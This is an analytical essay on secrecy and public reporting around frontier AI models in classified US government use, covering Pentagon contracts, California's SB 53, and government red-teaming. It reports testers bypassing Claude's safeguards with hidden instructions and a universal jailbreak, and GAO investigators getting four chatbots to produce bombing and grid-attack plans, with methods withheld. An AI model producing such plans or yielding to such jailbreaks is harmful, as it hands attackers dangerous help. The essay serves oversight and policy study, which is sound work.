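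OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company send engineers to military commands, including ones in a theatre of war. The government blacked out all the text under the amendment's heading "System Oversight". This is probably the section readers would most want to compare with OpenAI's statements about how it enforces its limits. The Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but that may only be because their classified agreements weren't in the release, so this doesn't show that those companies have no oversight terms.

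The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify its deletions from the lists of work the companies were to deliver. A lab can't waive military secrecy, but it could probably do a good deal about corporate confidentiality by telling the department that it doesn't object to the release of a given paragraph.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents led to a dispute over whether it was a contract. The document, numbered P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI must deliver, and defines them as models made for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely refuse requests. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

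The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the site had asked for only final, signed documents and that nothing in the release was marked as a draft. When the site asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the agreement it had received was final, the lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

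OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department. He said that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, that the department had agreed to remove it, and that the company had "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, also suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain fully how it had got past the department's reviewers and lawyers, then stopped answering. Days later the government's lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

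That was the situation when The Intercept published its story in early September 2026. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reported no resolution on 13 September, and neither side seems to have released the signed text since.

OpenAI's version is plausible. Drafts often carry the same number as the final document, so the signature of 6 February doesn't prove which text the company accepted. OpenAI had also said publicly in February that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". But the Pentagon's denial is narrower than the company's because it covers only active contracts, and the phrase could have been in an earlier version that an amendment replaced. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, and the government has blacked out all the text under it. The government could settle the dispute by releasing that paragraph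 and the signed P00003.

It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant in practice. Khlaaf took it to mean "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer refusals of harmless military questions, which a customer could reasonably want, since commercial models often refuse such questions because they contain words such as "strike" or "target". The document is consistent with either reading because it gives no examples of requests the model should accept. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but it disclosed the lawsuit and quoted the denials at length.

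### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google has published no terms from its classified agreement. The public knows about them from The Information, a technology news site that cited one person familiar with the deal, and from Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, which relayed that report in April 2026. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

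Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that the words "not intended for, and should not be used for" express a wish and have no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore them without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. By these accounts, Google has less control than OpenAI, which says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. But this comparison relies on a leak about Google's deal and OpenAI's description of its own, so the full contracts could change the conclusion.

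Google replied publicly that it remains committed to the consensus against those two uses, and that offering access to its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. More than 600 of its employees had asked it to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google's own representatives could not know how the military was using the technology.

xAI has disclosed even less. It has a classified agreement, and neither it nor a leak has supplied any of the wording. It did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract, and nor did Google or Anthropic.

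Anthropic has been open about the two uses it refused but has disclosed much less about what it had signed before. In March 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that no language from Anthropic's original Pentagon contract was public, and presumed that the company was wise not to share any without the department's permission. He was confident, partly from private sources, that the contract had banned domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons with no person involved in the decision to kill. He also believed that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries on the classified network, but did not know whether the contract gave them that right or the Pentagon merely allowed it. The Intercept later obtained Anthropic's 2025 paperwork, but the passages it has quoted don't include either ban.

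More came out in court, where Anthropic set out its side in a 48-page complaint, which Space War described in March, and the government had to give reasons for excluding the company. The appeal court's September ruling, for example, includes the government's evidence about refused queries and a disputed operation. OpenAI, Google and xAI have had no similar public dispute with the Pentagon, and their dealings with it over individual operations remain unknown.

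## Publishing safety findings on models in classified use

A lab can usually keep the terms of a Pentagon contract private, but it has less freedom to withhold its safety findings. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish some of these findings, whoever the customer is. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains several exceptions that matter for classified work, but no blanket exemption for models supplied to the military.

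### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The four main labs presumably exceed both thresholds.

Most of the act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of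 its developer or user. Much of the argument over classified AI therefore falls outside the act. Mass surveillance isn't a catastrophic risk under this definition, and an invented fuel figure usually isn't either.

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It must apply to the developer's frontier models generally, with no exception for those that only one customer can use. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

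The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a report can be required for a model the public will never be able to use.

The ban on misleading statements extends beyond these reports and would also cover a blog post or an interview. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies this large.

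### Lawful activity of the federal government

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If, in a lawful operation, Cyber Command let a model attack an enemy's power grid with little human supervision and the attack did $2 billion of damage, the incident would be excluded, even though it might otherwise qualify.

Accidents are harder to judge. The same model might slip out of its operators' control and attack hospitals nobody had chosen as targets. A lab could argue that this risk comes from the federal operation, since the model would not have been there without it. A critic could answer that the risk comes from a defect in the model, and that losing control of a weapon is not part of anyone's lawful activity. The critic's argument is probably stronger, because the act lists evading a user's control as a danger in its own right and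 directs courts to interpret it liberally. But the act's wording is loose enough for a lab to defend its view.

It is also unclear how a lab would know that an activity is lawful. The report is due when the model is deployed, before most of the operations have happened, and the lab won't see many of them even afterwards. The lab would probably take the Pentagon's word that they are lawful.

The exclusion also narrows the ban on misleading statements. A lab that played down the dangers of a lawful cyber operation might not violate it, because those dangers do not count as "catastrophic risk". The lab would still have to tell the truth about whether it had followed its framework.

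### Redactions for national security

A lab may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Classified test results would qualify for redaction. The lab must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The duty to describe redactions is the useful part for the public. If a lab notes that it has withheld "cyber test results for a government version", readers at least learn that the version exists and that someone tested it. However, the lab has to describe what it withheld only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it might not have to describe anything about a compartmented project whose existence is secret.

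Keeping the unredacted version for five years may also be difficult, since the lab may need the agency's permission to keep classified material more than two years after the contract ends. If the agency refused, the federal rule would prevail. The lab doesn't have to send the unredacted version to anyone in the meantime, so a state official would normally be unable to check whether the deletions were necessary.

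### Models supplied for development or evaluation

A lab does not "deploy" a model if it gives the model to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This lets labs send unreleased models to outside testers without publishing a report first. The exception may also matter for the Pentagon, whose 2025 agreements with the labs were for prototypes. A lab might argue that a prototype is an evaluation almost by definition.

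That argument is good for a trial in which cleared staff put test questions to the model to see whether it is accurate enough to buy. It is poor once analysts rely on the answers in their daily work, even if the contract still calls the project a prototype. It might or might not hold for a long pilot that mixes real work with feedback to the lab. The text doesn't specify whether the lab's purpose or the customer's counts. The purpose must also be to develop or evaluate the model itself, and a trial of whether planners save time arguably evaluates something else.

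### When a federal contract conflicts with the act

Section 5(d) has the broadest potential effect. The act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. The California Legislature didn't define "strictly". The natural meaning is that the lab can't obey both the act and the contract, so a contract that only makes publication awkward would not be enough.

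Suppose the contract has the usual clause requiring approval before release. If the lab asks to publish a short report and the contracting officer refuses, the lab appears unable to comply with both the contract and its duty to publish. It is hard to see a conflict if the lab never asks, because approval might have let it comply with both. The words "to the extent" also excuse the lab only from the part of the duty that conflicts with the contract. A refusal to release test scores wouldn't excuse the lab from publishing the model's intended uses in general terms.

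The act's exception covers contracts between a federal entity and the developer. Anthropic first reached classified users through Palantir, and a subcontract with a company like Palantir is not literally a contract with a federal entity. Classification law would still protect classified information, because the act separately does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But a publicity clause that covers unclassified facts might have less force in a subcontract than in a direct contract with the government.

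A more serious weakness of the exception is that the parties write the contract themselves. A lab and a department that both prefer silence could agree to a clause forbidding the lab to publish anything about the model, which would create the conflict that excuses the lab from publishing. The public usually can't read the contract, so readers who noticed a missing report couldn't tell whether the clause existed, how broad it was or who had asked for it.

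### A fine-tuned model for the Pentagon

As an example of how the rules combine, suppose a lab has already published a system card for a commercial model above the computing threshold. It fine-tunes the model on intelligence reports and trains it to refuse fewer questions about weapons. It then runs the new version on a Secret network, where analysts use it every day under a direct contract the Pentagon has announced.

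The new version is a frontier model, since the original training counts towards the threshold. The lab has deployed it, because analysts are using it for work and not mainly to test it. (If the Pentagon had done the fine-tuning with its own staff, the lab would have supplied only the original, and it probably wouldn't owe a new report.)

The remaining question is whether the lab has "substantially modified" the model. The act largely lets the lab decide, but the lab's framework must describe how it does so. Extra training on military abbreviations would probably not count under any sensible test. Training that weakens refusals about weapons removes a safeguard against one of the listed dangers, and a framework that ignored such a change would be hard to defend. So a report is probably due here. If the lab's published test led to the opposite answer, the old system card would be enough, and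 the public might never learn that a second version existed.

The report could be an addendum to the existing card:

| What the act requires | What the lab could publish about the Pentagon version |
|---|---|
| Website and a way to contact the lab | Everything |
| Release date | The date, or a vaguer one if the day would reveal an operation |
| Languages and types of output | The same list as for the commercial model, perhaps without a language added for a particular target |
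| Intended uses | "Analysis for national security customers", without the tasks |
| Generally applicable restrictions | The ordinary usage rules; limits negotiated with one customer are arguably not "generally applicable" |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Tests the lab ran on its own data, with classified results removed |
| Involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework | Probably a short answer on each |

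The lab can leave out its assessment of lawful military operations because the definition excludes that risk, but it must still include the risk that an outsider steals the weights and uses the less restrained model to design a pathogen, since such theft is not federal activity. It might redact details of that assessment, but it should still summarise what it can and describe what it removed.

The lab would have to submit the addendum to the Pentagon for approval before publishing it. If the Pentagon rejected some sentences, section 5(d) or the redaction rule would probably excuse the lab from publishing them. If it rejected the whole addendum, the lab would have a good argument that it had no obligation to publish anything, though a court might ask whether the contract entitled the Pentagon to reject all of it.

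The lab should also recheck its other published statements. The claim that "all our models refuse to help with biological weapons" may have been true when the lab wrote it, but if the Pentagon version now gives that help, repeating the claim could be a violation even if the lab owes no new report.

No court appears to have interpreted any of these provisions, and the attorney general may never learn enough about a classified model to bring a case that would settle what they mean.

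### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own statute, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), written to explain a federal bill, describes both as closely related to SB 53. That similarity is only a rough guide for classified work, where the answer can depend on one small clause. No state can punish a lab for keeping a secret that federal law requires it to keep. An ordinary publicity clause about unclassified facts is different, because a contract doesn't normally override state law on its own. California's section 5(d) lets such a clause override the state's law, but a lab could rely on one in New York or Illinois only if that state's statute has an equivalent provision.

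Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that an army, a private company or anyone else puts on the market, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers dual-use products. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the safety duties for the most capable general models apply to the models themselves. A lab that sells a model commercially in Europe therefore still has those duties even if a defence ministry also uses it.

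The European rules probably wouldn't cover the version in the example, because the lab never put it on the European market. Where the rules do apply, labs that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send a full report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### The federal bill

Congress may replace or supplement the state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July, borrows much of SB 53, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Unlike SB 53, it directly addresses secret deployments. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security" may delay publishing its report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. But it must send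 the report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by the time of the confidential deployment.

A version built for the Pentagon may never have another customer, so publication could be put off for ever. The public would then get less than under California's law, which at least calls for a redacted report. But oversight inside the government could improve, because someone outside the Pentagon would receive the findings when the model went into use. The Under Secretary would also get an unredacted copy of any report that a lab published with deletions. How well this would work for classified findings is uncertain, because the lab would still need the controlling agency's authorisation to share them, and the deferral clause doesn't give it.

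The bill would give labs less control over when a report is due, since the Under Secretary would write the criteria for a "substantial modification". But its ban on false statements is much narrower than California's. It covers only statements in the transparency report, so a misleading blog post about a classified deployment would not violate it. Even in the report, a statement is banned only if the developer knew that it was inaccurate or would leave a false impression.

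That difference matters because the July text would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind. Trahan's office named the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as the ones it had in mind, in a summary that left out the deferral for confidential deployments. Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full wording, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If California's duty survived, a lab couldn't rely on the federal deferral alone and would still have to work through the steps above.

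The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the wider package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text is still the latest full version. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

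### What the labs have published

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, the best-known government variant, a set of models for American national security agencies that only people working in classified environments can use. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models and that they refused less often with classified material. Both claims can be true, but a model trained to behave differently may get different results on the same tests. Anthropic did not publish Claude Gov's results with the announcement.

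No system card or risk report from any of the four main labs appears to cover a government variant separately. The cards describe the commercial models, so readers have to guess how far the findings apply to government variants. OpenAI's Pentagon paperwork mentions "Mission Models", which may be similar, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a card for any of them.

The missing reports don't prove anyone has broken the law. SB 53 was not in force when Anthropic announced Claude Gov. A later variant might be too small a change to need a report, or section 5(d) might excuse the lab. But if labs have been relying on the redaction rule, their published documents should by now include notes describing what they withheld about government models, and there don't seem to be any.

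The labs' safety frameworks don't appear to exempt government customers outright, and such an exemption would be hard to reconcile with SB 53, though some frameworks allow them to be treated differently. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equal assurance. xAI's framework of August 2025 raised the possibility of offering a model's full functionality only to trusted parties, including government agencies. This may be sensible, since a vetted biodefence laboratory has reasons to ask questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer for a stranger. But the public model card would then describe the safer version rather than the one trusted users receive.

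Anthropic also treats government work separately in its other policies. It has granted selected agencies contractual exceptions to its usage policy, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. The constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have, covers only its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic disclosed this limit but didn't publish an equivalent document for its specialised models.

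Labs could fill part of this gap without revealing much. Anthropic has already disclosed that Claude Gov exists and that it refuses less. Each system card could also include a paragraph on whether a government version of the model is in use, whether the lab repeated its catastrophic risk tests on that version, and whether anyone outside the company checked the results.

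## Publishing results of classified government tests

If a lab said that an outsider had checked its government model, readers would still have to trust the checker. For some dangers, the checker has to be the government. Only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge whether a chatbot has given real help with one, and nearly all of them hold clearances and can't publish what they know. Governments therefore use secret knowledge to test commercial models, and the public learns the results only if a lab, an agency or a politician discloses them.

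### Nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented case began in April 2024, when Anthropic started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test whether people could misuse them to develop a weapon. Anthropic disclosed the work that November. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

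Anthropic supplied the model, and the NNSA supplied the knowledge of the threat and did the testing. The two don't seem to have published their agreement, so its terms on who owns the findings and who reviews publications are unknown. Regardless of those terms, nuclear secrecy law may well determine what can be published. A transcript in which Claude correctly answered a question about weapon design would probably be Restricted Data, which Anthropic couldn't release or even show to most of its staff.

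In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of evaluations by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and that the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers learn that the tests took place, but not whether the model had no useful information to offer about nuclear weapons or could provide a good deal and needed new safeguards. Anthropic may not know much about the individual answers either.

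### A classifier built from a secret list

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a safeguard that they could describe in public. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and it separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They announced it on 21 August 2025, when it was already running on a limited amount of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic described how they made it:

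1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA provided, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the cycle.

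The tests used artificial prompts because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic didn't state what share of the prompts were dangerous, but these figures imply it was about 73%. The errors, 3.8% of all prompts, must all have been dangerous prompts that the classifier missed, and it missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

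Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have almost a one in ten chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear physics is a student, a patient or someone reading the news. If 100,000 such people talked to Claude and ten others wanted a bomb, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce a thousand mistaken flags and at most ten correct ones.

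Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged dangerous questions from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was on. The red-team result is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

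Outsiders can't check the indicators or the test prompts, because neither is public. The NNSA confirmed that the classifier's labels were right for the prompts it was shown, but this doesn't establish that those prompts covered the ways a weapons programme would ask for help. Anthropic also didn't specify whether it calculated the final figures on fresh prompts or on ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the result look better than it was, and Anthropic could say whether it did so without revealing any indicators.

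Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. A second lab's results would help check Anthropic's engineering, but probably not the NNSA's list, since both labs would rely on that list.

### What CAISI and the UK institute publish

Most US government testing of frontier models goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

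On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release, including in classified environments. Labs often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, because refusals would hide what a model can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

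CAISI can draw on other agencies' secret knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it leads. The taskforce's first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A single evaluation could therefore combine secrets from several agencies, each of which might need to approve the release of its part.

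The May announcement doesn't cover who owns the findings, who approves publication or whether a lab may quote its results. Only a few of the 40 evaluations seem to have led to public reports. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, hacking and software development. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company and had no confidential access to protect.

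The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It has published more than CAISI about how models in general are changing, but often without naming them. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models that it identified only by colours. A broader report in December 2025 described two years of testing, mostly without scores for individual models. These publications help readers follow how a danger is growing, but they are less useful for checking whether a particular lab's system card is accurate.

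Labs can also publish what government testers find. In its account of working with both institutes, Anthropic said it had given the testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could see how close each attack came to succeeding. CyberScoop reported that the testers found ways to bypass Claude's protections with hidden instructions, as well as a universal jailbreak, which gets around the safeguards for many kinds of request. Anthropic could fix these weaknesses and then describe them in general terms. It can't do the same with a secret fact about bomb design, because the fact stays dangerous after the lab improves its model.

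### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The deadline was 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

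The process also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Labs may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

The order's only provision on releasing results is that agencies should share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase it doesn't define. The order doesn't forbid publication, but it also doesn't require anyone to tell the public anything, including whether a model has crossed the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the arrangement may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice.

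The access provision adds a second kind of secrecy through its confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which seem meant mainly to protect the labs' models and intellectual property. The government and the lab could then each decline to publish a result because it contains the other's secrets. A lab can still publish cyber tests that it ran on its own data, but readers couldn't compare them with the classified benchmark.

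There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Publishing the tasks would let developers train their models on them, and might reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the fact that a model is covered, although the government might worry that disclosing it would lead people to try to steal the model.

On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The measures don't seem to have become public since. They may be sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies have made firm commitments or are still discussing ideas, let alone whether anyone is keeping to any commitments made.

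### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

In June 2026 the public learned of a secret test from two people who described it differently. The first was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a banking committee hearing on 11 June, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source.

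The second, an unnamed US official, made a much weaker claim in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), published on 23 June. By this account, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software. Within hours, the model identified "certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive government systems. The official added that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

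Finding a vulnerability is different from exploiting it, and "certain vulnerabilities" could mean far less than "almost all" systems. Both accounts could still be true if the model found the flaws within hours and a later stage of the test showed that it could exploit them. Warner may also have simplified what Rudd told him, or the official may have been playing it down. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*). The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the Associated Press had relied on one unnamed official and that nobody was alleging an intrusion from outside.

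Tom's Hardware, citing The Economist, still reported the stronger version, that Mythos had got into almost all the classified systems "belonging to" the NSA, although Warner had spoken only of "our" systems. The article linked the test to a government directive that month barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had disabled both for all customers to comply, but said the government's concern didn't warrant it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

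The test could have helped settle that argument. If other models had failed on the same systems, the directive would have been easier to defend. But the public has only a senator's second-hand summary and an anonymous correction, and doesn't know how many systems the agencies tested, whether they tried any other model, or how much human experts helped.

### Four chatbots and four attack plans

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a test that relied on no classified knowledge, but it still withheld much of the evidence. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted somewhat, but the investigators got around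 this and had an attack plan from each in less than 12 hours. A bomb squad commander confirmed that a device in one of the plans would detonate.

The GAO withheld its prompts, its methods of bypassing the safeguards and the details of the attacks. It also labelled the chatbots A to D, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that the GAO was concerned disclosure would help others repeat the experiments. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. He thought staying silent would be like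 "putting your head in the sand".

WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reported that the company's letter to the GAO asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. This request is fair because Anthropic already has strong reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, so telling it the method carries much less risk than telling the public.

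At least one company discussed more than 300 actual prompts with the GAO, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI said it reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. No outsider has verified that result. The public has not seen the evidence for either the government's claim that the old model failed or OpenAI's claim that the new one does better.

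The companies' objections help readers judge the test. Anthropic argued that the GAO hadn't compared the results with what the investigators could have found without a chatbot. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators added themselves. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans (MeriTalk, 2026). The GAO also accepted Anthropic's points that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between platforms.

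The GAO's test is good evidence that a determined user could get dangerous material from all four chatbots, but poor evidence of how often this would happen or how much it would help a terrorist. Readers can tell this without seeing the prompts because the GAO described the test's design, admitted its limits and printed the companies' replies.

### Which details are dangerous?

The case for withholding attack details depends partly on how long they stay useful to attackers. A lab may be able to block a jailbreak within weeks, after which a general description of it should do little harm, but a correct bomb recipe stays useful indefinitely. The NNSA's indicators would probably stay useful for a long time too, because the underlying physics won't change and anyone who had the list could reword their questions to avoid matching it.

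Publishing scores can also be dangerous. If the NNSA announced that a model had answered most of its secret questions correctly, a foreign weapons programme would know which model to jailbreak or steal. This is a good reason to delay publication until the lab has added safeguards. If the model's weights were already free to download, it might be a reason never to publish the score, because nobody could recall the copies.

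Whether to publish the chatbots' names is a harder question, because doing so could help attackers decide where to start but could also help customers see which company needs to improve. The names would have been of little use to either group in the GAO's report, because each chatbot was tested only once, and not always in the same scenario. Publishing them would mostly have encouraged comparisons that the evidence couldn't support. The case for publishing names would be much stronger with a larger test that gave every model the same tasks, at least once the companies had fixed the problem.

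Much of what outsiders need to know is less sensitive, such as which version the government tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many trials there were, who judged the answers and whether the lab's fix worked when retested. Agencies might have to withhold some of these details for a particular system, but rarely all of them. Anthropic could also publish the nuclear classifier's false alarm rate on real traffic, since that figure comes from its own users' conversations and needn't reveal any of them.

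Without such details, people tend to believe whichever claim suits them. Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring accuracy figure, and a politician who wants stricter rules has an interest in an alarming story, though both may be sincere. In the Mythos case, the NSA has good reason not to list the systems or their flaws, but it could probably say, without identifying any system, whether the model broke into anything or only found weaknesses.

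## Access for outside evaluators

No neutral party took part in the Mythos test. Anthropic had made the model, the government owned the systems the model probed, and both had reasons to keep the result quiet. An independent evaluator with access could have told the public which account was right. As far as the public record shows, no such evaluator has examined a frontier model in classified use.

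### What an evaluator needs to see

Anyone can test a public chatbot with an account and a list of questions. Judging how a model behaves in a particular deployment takes more, and secrecy affects each item differently:

| What the evaluator needs | Why it matters | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | Extra training can change behaviour | A version trained on classified documents may itself be classified, since it might repeat them |
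| System prompts (standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything) | They can make a model more or less willing to help | The customer may have written them, and they may describe its mission |
| Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers | They determine what reaches the user | The lab can show its standard filters, but perhaps not one customer's settings |
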